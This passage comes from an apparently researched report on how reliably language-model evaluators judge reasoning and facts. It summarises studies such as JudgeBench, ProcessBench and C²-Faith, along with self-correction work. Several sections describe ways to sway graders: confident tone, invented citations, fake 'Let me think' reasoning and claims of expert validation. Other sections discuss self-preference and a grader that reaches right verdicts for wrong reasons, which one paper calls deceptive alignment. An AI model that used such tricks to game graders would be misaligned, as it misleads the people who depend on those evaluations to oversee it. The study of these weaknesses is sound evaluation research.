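Claude's figures warrant more caution than GPT-4o's because they vary widely between the models it evaluated, and the paper doesn't explain why. Without the reasoning, Claude accepted 91% of Qwen3-8B's right answers, 36% of Qwen3-14B's, 29% of Qwen3-32B's and 92% of DeepSeek-V3.1's, even though the prompt was the same each time.

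### Irrelevant sentences and false ones

Natural reasoning varies in too many ways to show which features change an evaluator's verdict. For a more controlled test, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into Qwen3-8B's reasoning on Natural Questions. The sentences were about the Earth's orbit, the freezing and boiling points of water, the number of bones in an adult skeleton, and the largest ocean and tallest mountain. In another version, the sentence about the Earth's orbit falsely gave its length as 100 days instead of 365.

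The table shows the share of answers that each evaluator accepted. This test used a different set of answers, of which 44.8% were right.

| What the evaluator saw | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 50.6% | 45.2% | 63.0% | 74.8% |
| Answer and original reasoning | 48.6% | 24.4% | 91.0% | 97.2% |
| Four true sentences at the start | 18.4% | 1.0% | 61.0% | 92.8% |
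| The same, with one sentence false | 13.4% | 1.0% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| Four true sentences at the end | 39.2% | 1.8% | 86.0% | 95.4% |
| The same, with one sentence false | 35.8% | 1.8% | 82.2% | 96.4% |

Adding four true sentences to the start of the passage lowered GPT-4o's pass rate by 30 points, and making one of them false lowered it by another 5. GPT-4o's verdicts therefore depended on the passage's coherence as well as the truth of its statements. Even if every answer GPT-4o accepted with the true sentences added was right, it must have rejected at least 59% of the right answers, so the lower pass rate doesn't mean it had become better at catching wrong ones.

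Llama-3.1-8B accepted almost everything in every version, so its judgments may have depended little on what the passages said. DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected nearly every answer when the insertion came at the start of the reasoning. Insertions at the end usually had less effect. Tu and colleagues compare this with human readers, who may distrust a whole argument that starts badly but forgive a mistake at the end.

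Tu and colleagues describe the true insertions as a test of fluency, but each inserted sentence is fluent by itself, so they actually test coherence and relevance. A reader might also reasonably suspect that a model has malfunctioned if its reasoning about a music video begins with the number of bones in the body.

This sensitivity is a problem for a fact-check rating. The true sentences don't make a passage less factually accurate, so they shouldn't lower its score unless the definition also penalises irrelevance, as Jin and colleagues' does. The evaluators here judged answers, and telling them to rate only the facts might have reduced the effect.

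The pass rate did not fall steadily as the number of false sentences rose. GPT-4o accepted 13.4%, 8.6%, 7.8% and 23.4% of the answers when one, two, three and "all" of the inserted statements were supposedly false. But the printed texts don't match these labels. The version labelled as having three false statements has an error in all four sentences, while the one labelled "all" still correctly calls the Pacific the largest ocean and Everest the tallest mountain. The decline would not be steady even if the last two results were swapped, so the test can't show how an evaluator responds to the number of errors.

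### Judging an answer in the same reply

In another test, Tu and colleagues examined whether a model is more likely to accept reasoning when the context shows that the reasoning is its own. Each Qwen3 model answered questions from Natural Questions and judged each answer in the same reply. They compared these judgments with those the same model made when it received the answer as a separate evaluator. The converted rates below give the share of wrong answers accepted, then the share of right answers accepted.

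| Model | Separate, answer only | Separate, with reasoning | Same reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42% / 73% | 49% / 84% | 49% / 84% |
| Qwen3-14B | 46% / 80% | 58% / 89% | 60% / 88% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77% / 94% | 74% / 95% | 68% / 93% |

Judging in the same reply gave much the same results as judging separately with the reasoning, though Qwen3-32B was slightly less likely to accept its own wrong answers. Identifying an answer as the model's own therefore doesn't seem to have made the model more likely to accept it. The test can't rule out self-preference, because the model judges its own text in every column.

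The table also gives reason to doubt the size of the main effect. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers with the reasoning, it accepted 49% of the wrong ones here but 86% in the main experiment. The question set was different, with 36.6% of the answers right instead of 23.2%, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference. In this set, the reasoning slightly widened Qwen3-8B's gap, from 31 to 35 points. The insertion test's result is closer to the main experiment's. Qwen3-8B passed 91% of the answers there when only 44.8% were right, so it accepted at least 84% of the wrong ones. Seeing the reasoning probably makes weak evaluators more lenient in most cases, but how much seems to depend on details that the paper doesn't explain.

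### Confident tone, citations and imitation reasoning

A passage can also be persuasive because of its style. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested how three newer evaluators respond to style on general-knowledge and maths questions. Each evaluator saw a right answer and a wrong one and had to choose the right one, so guessing would give 50%. Another model had rewritten the answers to favour the wrong one without changing what it claimed. There were 500 pairs for each kind of rewriting:

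- **Confident tone:** the wrong answer sounded certain and the right one tentative. One wrong answer called it "an indisputable fact" that hair and nails grow after death.
- **Made-up citations:** the wrong answer cited invented research and the right one was plain. One cited a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as evidence that phones die if charged past 100%.
- **Professional formatting:** a wrong maths solution had headings and typeset equations, while the right one was plain text.

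| Evaluator | Confident tone | Made-up citations | Professional formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 97.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 91.2% |

A confident tone rarely fooled these evaluators, at least on questions like these. The general-knowledge questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, and a capable model is likely to know many of the answers. Tone could matter more when the evaluator doesn't know the answer. Made-up citations fooled evaluators much more often, perhaps because an evaluator can't look up a paper and has to decide from memory whether it exists.

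Yin and colleagues report no results for the same pairs without the added style, so some of the errors may have occurred even without it. But a warning in the prompt about fake citations raised Gemma's accuracy from 51.0% to 74.8%, so it seems to have been able to choose correctly in many of the cases where the citations misled it.

Even text that barely resembles reasoning can sway an evaluator. In *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) inserted phrases such as "Let me think" between a right and a wrong option, then had 17 models choose between the two. On factual questions, accuracy typically fell by 2% to 9%. The wrong option always came second, so the phrase may simply have drawn attention to whatever followed it.

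Wang and colleagues added fake arguments for the wrong option and randomised the order. A short endorsement ("Most experts agree B is correct, as it is commonly cited") misled evaluators more than a longer argument or one that imitated self-correction, so elaborate reasoning is not always needed to mislead an evaluator.

These tests asked for a choice between two answers, but a fact-check rating scores one passage at a time. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a format closer to a fact-check rating. Fourteen evaluators scored deliberately flawed maths solutions from 0 to 5, with and without persuasive additions such as a claim that a maths expert had validated the solution. The additions often raised scores by a few percent, but they changed GPT-4o's scores only slightly, sometimes up and sometimes down. A shift of a few percent matters little if a wrong solution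 already scores far below a right one, but it could change the verdict on a solution close to the cut-off.

An evaluator that relied only on tone would do little better than guessing. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedging (expressions of doubt). Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

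### Evaluators that reason before the verdict

Tu and colleagues told their evaluators to give only a verdict. Reasoning first might have helped the evaluators resist persuasive passages. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) offers some support for this, as small Qwen3 models, with up to 4 billion parameters, judged more accurately when they reasoned before giving a verdict. However, the paper tested them on chat, safety and reasoning tasks, and did not compare verdicts with and without a generator's reasoning.

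An evaluator that reasons before it judges can also be easier to mislead. When Hwang and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 14B to explain its evaluation, persuasive additions tended to raise its scores more, because it often repeated the persuasive language in its justification. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to reason before they reply resisted fake arguments on factual questions better than standard models did, but phrases such as "Let me think" changed their choices more often.

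### Human readers

People may also find reasoning more persuasive than informative. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates hard exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. One group of 25 saw only the answers, and another group of 25 also saw the model's full reasoning.

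Palod and colleagues' figures suggest that seeing the full reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although the researchers conclude that reasoning makes people accept more answers whether or not they are right. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones, while those who also saw the full reasoning accepted 76% and 55%. These rates are calculated from the published precision and recall. The gap grew from about 8 points to 21, but with roughly 100 judgements of each kind per group, the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

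In a larger study, *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice flaws in the reasoning itself. They showed each of 800 people a picture, a short moral scenario and a model's reasoning about it, then asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Some passages had no deliberate error, and others contained a contradiction, a made-up detail or a missing step.

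| Passage | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No deliberate error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Made-up detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

A confident tone lowered people's odds of reporting an error by about 40% compared with a neutral tone, but had no clear effect on how much they agreed with the model or trusted it. Missing steps were the hardest flaw for people to notice. The models that Park and colleagues tested on the same passages detected contradictions and made-up details with high accuracy, but were also far less reliable at detecting missing steps.

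## Do newer evaluators find errors in reasoning more reliably?

Newer evaluators are far better than 2024 models at choosing the correct response from a pair, and probably better at finding mistakes in mathematics. There is much less evidence that they have improved at giving a single passage a score that reflects whether it is correct, which was the task in Bajpai and colleagues' experiment. As of November 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of that experiment with current models, so the evidence comes from related tests.

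Researchers have tested evaluators on three tasks: choosing the better of two responses, finding the wrong step in a solution, and judging a single passage. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. When an evaluator compares two responses, their differences show it where to look. If one response gives Lake Tanganyika's depth as 1,470 metres and the other gives it as 1,200, at least one must be wrong. An evaluator that sees only the passage with 1,200 metres has no conflicting figure to alert it to a possible error.

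### Choosing between two responses

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a test of 350 pairs of responses, each with one right and one wrong. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times, kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a right response with a wrong one. Since one model wrote both responses, the evaluator can't rely on differences in style. The test has 154 pairs on college-level exam knowledge, 98 on logic puzzles and similar reasoning problems, 56 on competition maths and 42 on programming.

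The evaluator judges each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped. It gets credit if it picks the right response both times, or picks it once and calls a tie once. An evaluator that guessed at random each time and never called a tie would score 25%. One that always picked the longer response would score about 50% if length were unrelated to correctness.

GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4 Turbo, scored 56.6% when prompted to write its own answer first and 50.9% with a simpler prompt. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before replying, scored 75.4%. Two years later, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested current models on the same pairs.

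| Evaluator | JudgeBench score | How the two orders count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | Both must support the right response |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | Both must support the right response |
| o1-preview | 75.4% | Both must support the right response |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% | Both must support the right response |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 84.4% | Averaged |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1% | Averaged |
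| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | Averaged |

Averaging is more lenient, since an evaluator whose verdict changes with the order still gets half the credit. If the 94.7% is a plain average of the verdicts in the two orders, Claude Opus 5.5 would score between 89.4% and 94.7% under the original rule. The lower figure assumes that it misjudged each question it got wrong in only one of the two orders. Even the lower figure is well above o3-mini's score, so the progress is real, though some of it could come from models having been trained on the questions, since JudgeBench has been public since 2024.

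It is less clear that the newer models have become better at checking reasoning. An evaluator that can solve the problem itself can pick the response whose answer matches its own without checking the reasoning. When Tan and colleagues asked models to solve the JudgeBench questions directly, GPT-4o got 54.6% right, close to its 56.6% as an evaluator, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 64% on both tasks. A model's JudgeBench score therefore partly measures how many of the questions it can answer.

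### Finding the first wrong step

In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an evaluator reads a step-by-step solution to a maths problem and has to name the earliest wrong step or reply that every step is right. The 3,400 solutions come from twelve open models and cover problems from primary-school to olympiad level. Up to five experts with doctoral-level training marked the errors in each solution, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed.

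The test stops at the first error because it is debatable whether the steps after it count as correct. If a solution wrongly calculates that x is 2 instead of 3, the next line may follow correctly from x = 2 and still lead to a wrong answer.

One problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360 to get 208, but then uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the two sides have opposite signs. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, found this error by testing the rule with θ = 30°.

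The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies,

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the evaluator names the right step and b is the share of flawless solutions that it clears. An evaluator that cleared everything would have an a of 0 and so an F1 of 0, which means that leniency can't earn a good score.

| Evaluator | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
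|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

All three models did worse on the olympiad-level problems than on school maths, but o1-mini's score fell much less than GPT-4o's. *GPRM* (2026), a paper about a model specially trained to check reasoning steps, reports that GPT-4o located the error in only 45.8% of the flawed OlympiadBench solutions. Its F1 score of 51.4 implies that it correctly judged a little under 60% of the flawless solutions to be error-free.

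Published ProcessBench scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. The best score when the benchmark launched in 2024 was 87.9, from o1-mini, and a current model could probably score higher.

Among ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found an error in the working of 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Less than 1% of cases had a wrong answer but no error in the working. If solutions were labelled by their final answers, a perfect pass/fail checker would, by the earlier formula, get an AUROC of 0.98 on GSM8K but only 0.74 on Omni-MATH. An evaluator that catches more errors can therefore score lower on hard maths when the test uses only the answer key.

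Some recent studies check one model's step-level judgments against another's. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), GPT-5-mini's step labels on a set of competition problems matched those from the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 with an F1 of 87.3%. Such agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy if the two models make the same mistakes, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that strong judges from different companies tend to be wrong about the same items. On a set of preference pairs, their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, and the six strongest judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones.

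### Detecting damage and locating it

In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 maths solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and had a model rewrite one step in the middle of each so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps. They did this so that they would know exactly where each error was. The evaluators were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, all released in 2025.

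In one task, the evaluator read the solution up to the target step and answered whether that step followed. In a harder task, it read the whole solution and had to give the number of the bad step, or reply that there was none. Mittal and Arike repeated both tasks on the undamaged solutions to count false alarms.

| Evaluator | Single step: bad steps flagged / sound steps flagged | Whole solution: damaged flagged / intact flagged | Right step named |
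|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% / 11% | 89% / 55% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% / 30% | 88% / 49% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 92% / 10% | 94% / 40% | 68% |

The evaluators were much better at detecting damage than at locating it. They reported an error in about 90% of the damaged solutions but identified the right step in only 56% to 68%. When they chose the wrong step, it tended to be too early, perhaps because they stopped at the first step that resembled an error.

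The false alarms make the detection rates less impressive. GPT-4.1 flagged 89% of the damaged solutions but also 55% of the intact ones, which gives a Youden's J of 0.34. For o4-mini, J was 0.82 on single steps and 0.54 on whole solutions. The lower figure is more relevant because a fact-check rating covers a whole passage. These evaluators erred towards strictness, unlike the GPT models in the 2024 experiment. This may be because they were asked for the number of the bad step, which suggests that there is one.

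A fact-checker would miss some of the inserted errors. One type of edit changes only the numbers in a step, and Mittal and Arike give the example of "5! = 120" becoming "4! = 24". Both equations are true, and the new one is an error only because the solution needs 5! at that point.

Another experiment deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the evaluators to score each solution's completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of those steps deleted, the average scores were 2.95 from GPT-4.1, 3.29 from DeepSeek-V3.1 and 2.91 from o4-mini, compared with a reference score of 2.17. The reference scores are not human judgements, because GPT-4.1 also produced them, with access to the deleted steps. Still, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a 3 or 4 to three quarters of the solutions that had lost most of their middle steps. Park and colleagues found, using moral scenarios, that people also have trouble noticing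 missing steps. Deleting steps adds no false statements, so an evaluator that rated only factual accuracy would be right to give such a solution full marks.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

An evaluator can also choose the right response without finding what is wrong with the other one. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Human experts had chosen the better response in each pair and explained why. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, and the researchers kept the cases with three to seven points. The evaluator listed its five most important reasons before choosing a response, and another model matched these with the experts' points, using each reason at most once. The resulting score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of the experts' points that the evaluator's reasons matched.

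In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. One response left out the product's name and broke the limit. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the other response. The explanation from o3 included both faults and three of the experts' four points, while the one from o3-mini included none of the four. It listed the better response's emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", as strengths, without counting the characters in either response.

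Across the whole test, o3 and o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models recovered only about 40% of the experts' points. Wang and colleagues call o3-mini's pattern "deceptive alignment", although nothing in the test suggests an intention to deceive.

The 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how much two human experts' reasons would overlap. An evaluator may have good reasons that the expert didn't write down, and five reasons can't cover every point when the expert listed seven. The gap between o3 and o3-mini is more informative, since both faced the same limits. Another limitation is that most of these pairs concerned general helpfulness, not factual accuracy.

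The researchers then trained an evaluator with a reward that multiplied a score for its reasons by a score for its verdict, so a right verdict with no valid reasons received no reward. Rationale consistency rose to 37%, compared with 25% after training on verdicts alone, and the new evaluator scored 82.0% on JudgeBench. *Judging the Justification* (2026) similarly trains evaluators on both their justifications and their verdicts.

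### Reasoning before the verdict

Much of the improvement since 2024 comes from evaluators that reason before they give a verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* isolates the effect of reasoning by running the same small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. The models chose the better of two responses from RewardBench, a collection of preference tests. They saw every pair in both orders, and guessing would give 50% accuracy. Each cell in the table lists the accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

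| Model size | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 64% → 83% | 45% → 47% | 48% → 48% | 52% → 70% |
| 1.7 billion | 86% → 93% | 47% → 60% | 72% → 72% | 66% → 87% |
| 4 billion | 95% → 96% | 60% → 79% | 84% → 88% | 77% → 96% |

Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by an average of 10.5 points and took 1.8 times as much computation. Instead showing the model seven worked examples raised its accuracy by 4.5 points and took eight times as much computation. Reasoning also made the model more likely to give the same verdict after a change of order, from 83% of the time to 91%.

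For the two larger models, the gains were biggest on maths and code and smallest on safety or ordinary chat. On safety, a written list of criteria helped the largest model more than reasoning did (95% against 88%), probably because those questions depend on a policy that the model can't infer. The smallest model stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety even with reasoning, so an evaluator seems to need a minimum ability before reasoning helps with such questions.

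Subramanian found a similar effect on JudgeBench with a newer small model, Qwen3.5-4B. It scored 65.6% without reasoning and 84.0% with it, which is about the same as the much larger GPT-5.6 scored without reasoning. The comparison is slightly uneven because the reasoning version was tested on each pair in only one order. It was also slow, taking a median of 117 seconds per judgement on a laptop.

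### Why facts are harder to check than calculations

An evaluator can check a calculation using only the passage and the rules of arithmetic. For example, it can redo the division to check a claim that half of 48 is 20. More reasoning gives it more chances to redo calculations or to test a general rule on an example, as QwQ-32B-Preview did with the cosine rule.

A factual claim is different because the evidence lies outside the passage. An evaluator can't calculate the depth of Lake Tanganyika, so it has to recall the figure or look it up. Reasoning can help it recall related facts or detect conflicting statements in the passage, but can't supply facts the model never learned.

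The JudgeBench results for o3-mini fit this account fairly well. Users can set how much this model reasons, and the gain from more reasoning depended heavily on the type of question.

| Type of question | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 63.0% | 62.3% | 67.5% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 69.4% | 86.7% | 89.8% |
| Maths | 83.9% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Programming | 83.3% | 92.9% | 100.0% |

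Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score by 20 points on the puzzles but by under 5 on the knowledge questions, where it was weakest at every setting. Its maths score also rose little, but it started much higher. The knowledge questions come from exams in subjects such as physics, chemistry and law, so some also involve calculation. The improvement might have been even smaller on purely factual questions.

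The gap between GPT-4o's results as a solver and as an evaluator also varies by subject. It solved 58.9% of the maths questions but judged 75.0% of the maths pairs correctly, which suggests that checking a mathematical solution is easier than producing one. On knowledge, the two figures were 48.7% and 50.7%, so seeing the candidate answers hardly helped. On programming, it was worse at judging than at solving. Gemini 1.5 Pro, however, gained 16 points on knowledge, where it had solved only 33.1% of the questions.

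Even within maths, the evaluators in Mittal and Arike's experiment relied on content they could recompute. The bad steps that o4-mini caught had a higher density of mathematical symbols than the ones it missed (0.235 against 0.139). It more often accepted bad steps written in ordinary words, commenting that they followed directly. Science explanations are mostly ordinary words, so high scores on maths tests probably overstate how well the same evaluator would check them.

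There are few results for current models on purely factual material. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's exam answers are close to purely factual, although their evaluators saw the verified answer. Average accuracy was about 96%, but it was much lower on the items that they class as ambiguous. On those, the open model GLM-5.3 was right 62.3% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 70.2%. Nearly nine in ten of GLM-5.3's errors on these items were false acceptances.

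### Scoring one passage at a time

An evaluator that always picks the right response from a pair could still be poor at scoring responses separately. Suppose it gives right answers a 5 and wrong answers a 4 on easy questions, but a 3 and a 2 on hard ones. The right answer to each question still outscores the wrong one. But if half of the questions are hard, a wrong answer to an easy question outscores a right answer to a hard one in a quarter of all comparisons between right and wrong answers. The AUROC across all the answers is then 0.75, and no cut-off gives a J above 0.5.

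The same doubt applies to evaluators that rank responses well, even when they score each response separately. Subramanian had evaluators score 16 responses to each question on a scale of 1 to 100, then checked whether the top-scoring response was correct. It was correct for 94.6% of the questions with Claude Opus 5.5, 91.2% with GPT-5.6 using reasoning, and 74.4% with GPT-5.6 not using reasoning. These scores clearly contain information about correctness, but a user with only one passage would also need to know whether a score of 80 means the same thing for every question.

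Maths provides the most encouraging results for judging a single passage. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compares models' pass/fail grades for 200 proofs with human grades. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human grades on 85.5% of the proofs and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, agreed on about 87.5% at roughly a hundredth of Opus's cost, though its higher agreement could be due to chance. The two more expensive models were somewhat better at ranking the proofs by quality. Like all raw agreement rates, these percentages depend on how many of the proofs were good.

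Weaker evaluators may also detect more than their written verdicts show. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports AUROCs for three older open models that judged mathematical solutions with a yes or a no. The AUROCs were between 0.52 and 0.70 for the verdicts, and between 0.70 and 0.87 for the probability that the model assigned to "yes". Qwen2.5 improved most, from 0.58 to 0.87 on school maths. When a correct and an incorrect solution received the same verdict, the model usually assigned a higher probability of "yes" to the correct one.

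Outside maths, a newer model is not always a better evaluator. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) describes a test in which evaluators read conversations between customers and an airline's or shop's automated agent, and judged whether the agent had completed its task. The testing environment recorded the true outcome.

| Evaluator | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
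| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28% | 25% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 57% | 19% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34% | 42% | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 7% | 79% | 0.14 |

The newer GPT-6 Sol differed from GPT-5 mini mainly in being stricter. Their d′ scores, which are meant to remove the effect of strictness, were about equal (0.67 and 0.70). Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly the best at 1.26, but it still accepted more than a quarter of the failures.

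The agents were a Claude model and GPT-4o, and Claude succeeded more often. Three of the four evaluators accepted Claude's failures 17 to 23 points more often than GPT-4o's on the same tasks. Self-preference could explain this for Claude Opus 5.5, but not for Gemini 3.5 Flash or GPT-5 mini. Stronger agents may fail more convincingly. Tu and colleagues suspected something similar about reasoning from stronger generators.

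*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) reports the recent test most similar to a 1-to-5 fact-check rating. Twenty language models explained why a set of rules had denied a request, such as an application for public housing or student aid. The researcher could compute from the rules which reasons were genuine, and so labelled explanations by their reasons rather than by a final answer, which avoids the main weakness of the 2024 experiment.

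Evaluators including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna then rated the correctness of the stated reasons from 1 to 5. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or a 5. Their scores separated explanations that named a genuine reason from those that didn't with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.56, slightly worse than the invented evaluator's 0.58. Some of this could be noise in the labels, because a language model extracted the reasons from each explanation and agreed well, but not perfectly, with a human check. The rules of a benefits agency are also a narrower subject than science. Even so, a current model produced the same high scores and weak discrimination that Bajpai and colleagues saw in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

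Many of these explanations also had a fault that checking their truth could not reveal. For example, one family had too much money to qualify for public housing and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify them. The explanation mentioned only the money, so if the family reduced its assets, it would be turned down again because of the home. When several rules applied, even a computed check of whether the explanation named a genuine reason predicted no better than chance whether the family could act on it successfully (AUROC 0.49). A strong evaluator did much better when Arunkumar V asked it whether acting on the explanation would work, instead of whether the reasons were correct.

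## What goes wrong when a model grades its own reasoning?

Developers often have a model check its own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, describe a coding agent that reviews its own changes and a medical assistant that checks whether its advice included the right safety warnings. Such a check can pass a wrong answer because the model makes the same error when checking as it did when answering, or because it favors its own output.

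Shared error happens when a model has learned something false. Suppose it has learned that Lake Tanganyika is 1,700 metres deep. When it writes this figure in a passage and then checks the passage, it compares the figure with the same false memory and finds no mistake. It would accept the figure from any other writer too. Self-preference means that a model scores its own text higher than the quality warrants. It might give its own passage a 5 and another model's passage a 3, even if both contain the same error.

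### Mistakes that a second look can't catch

Models also make slips, such as an arithmetic mistake that they would avoid on most other attempts, and they have a fair chance of catching those. Let s be the share of a model's wrong passages that depend on something false it has learned, and let c be the share of its slips that it catches. If it accepts every learned mistake, then

wrong passages accepted = s + (1 − s)(1 − c)

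If s is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the model accepts 68% of its wrong passages. Catching every slip would lower this only to 60%, so more careful checking can't bring the rate below s.

The mix of slips and learned mistakes varies between tasks. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each GSM8K school maths question nine times and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 76.7% for a single answer to 88.2%, so voting corrected about half of the errors. It usually wouldn't correct a false fact that the model had learned. On Bajpai and colleagues' science questions, GPT-4 Turbo's sampled answers were hardly more accurate than its main one, which hints that learned mistakes were more common there.

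### Asking a model to correct itself

Huang and colleagues mainly studied self-correction. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again, given the review. They tried up to two rounds on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In another version, they stopped as soon as the answer matched the answer key.

| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
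|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Reviewing lowered accuracy in every row unless the answer key guided it, and the key could have produced much of the improvement by itself. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that tried two of the other four at random whenever the first answer didn't match the key would fix half of the errors. That would raise GPT-3.5 Turbo to 87.9% and GPT-4 to 91.0%, and GPT-4 scored lower than 91.0% with its own reviews.

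Huang and colleagues conclude that language models cannot properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct. The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because most of the first answers were right. Let x be the share of first answers that are right, b the share of right answers that the model abandons, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then

accuracy after review = x(1 − b) + (1 − x)f

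GPT-4 initially scored 95.5% on GSM8K, so to avoid losing accuracy it had to fix wrong answers at about 21 times the rate at which it abandoned right ones. If it fixed half of its wrong answers and abandoned 5% of its right ones, it would be fairly good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but its accuracy would still fall to 93.0%.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after it reviewed its answers, so it must have abandoned at least 49% of its right answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant and that a request for a review may push the model to pick a different one. The wording of the request also mattered. Llama-2 70B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one review when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain.

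These models all date from 2023, before developers routinely trained models to reason at length before replying, so the results are poor evidence about current models. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey, identifies reliable outside feedback and large-scale fine-tuning as conditions that make self-correction work.

### Judging compared with answering

The generator-evaluator gap is the difference between how well a model answers questions and how well it judges the answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured it in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* by having models write several answers to each question and then choose the best. They scored answering by the accuracy of one of the model's answers picked at random, and judging by the accuracy of the answer the model chose.

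In 54 of 56 tests, the models' choices were not reliably better than picking at random. GPT-4 Turbo gained 0.7 points on school maths, 0.2 on trivia and 1.7 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Llama-2 7B lost 17 points on trivia.

Shared errors could keep gains small even for a fairly good judge, because no judge can choose a right answer when all of a model's answers to a question are wrong. Suppose a model gives both right and wrong answers to only 20% of the questions, and half of its answers to those questions are right. A perfect judge would then gain 10 percentage points over random choice, while a judge that chose correctly on 60% of those questions would gain only 2.

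Jiang and colleagues also replaced the wrong candidates with less plausible ones, such as the correct answers to other trivia questions. On trivia, the models' choices were then much more accurate than a random pick from their original answers. The models could therefore do the task, but they had trouble rejecting the more plausible wrong answers they had written themselves.

In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had models judge each other's answers to 905 trivia questions without seeing an answer key. GPT-4 Turbo answered 88% of the questions correctly, but on average only 80% of its verdicts were correct. Nearly all of this difference came from its verdicts on answers from Vicuna-13B, a small open model whose replies often included new questions that weren't in the prompt. Its verdicts on the other two models' answers were 87% and 88% correct.

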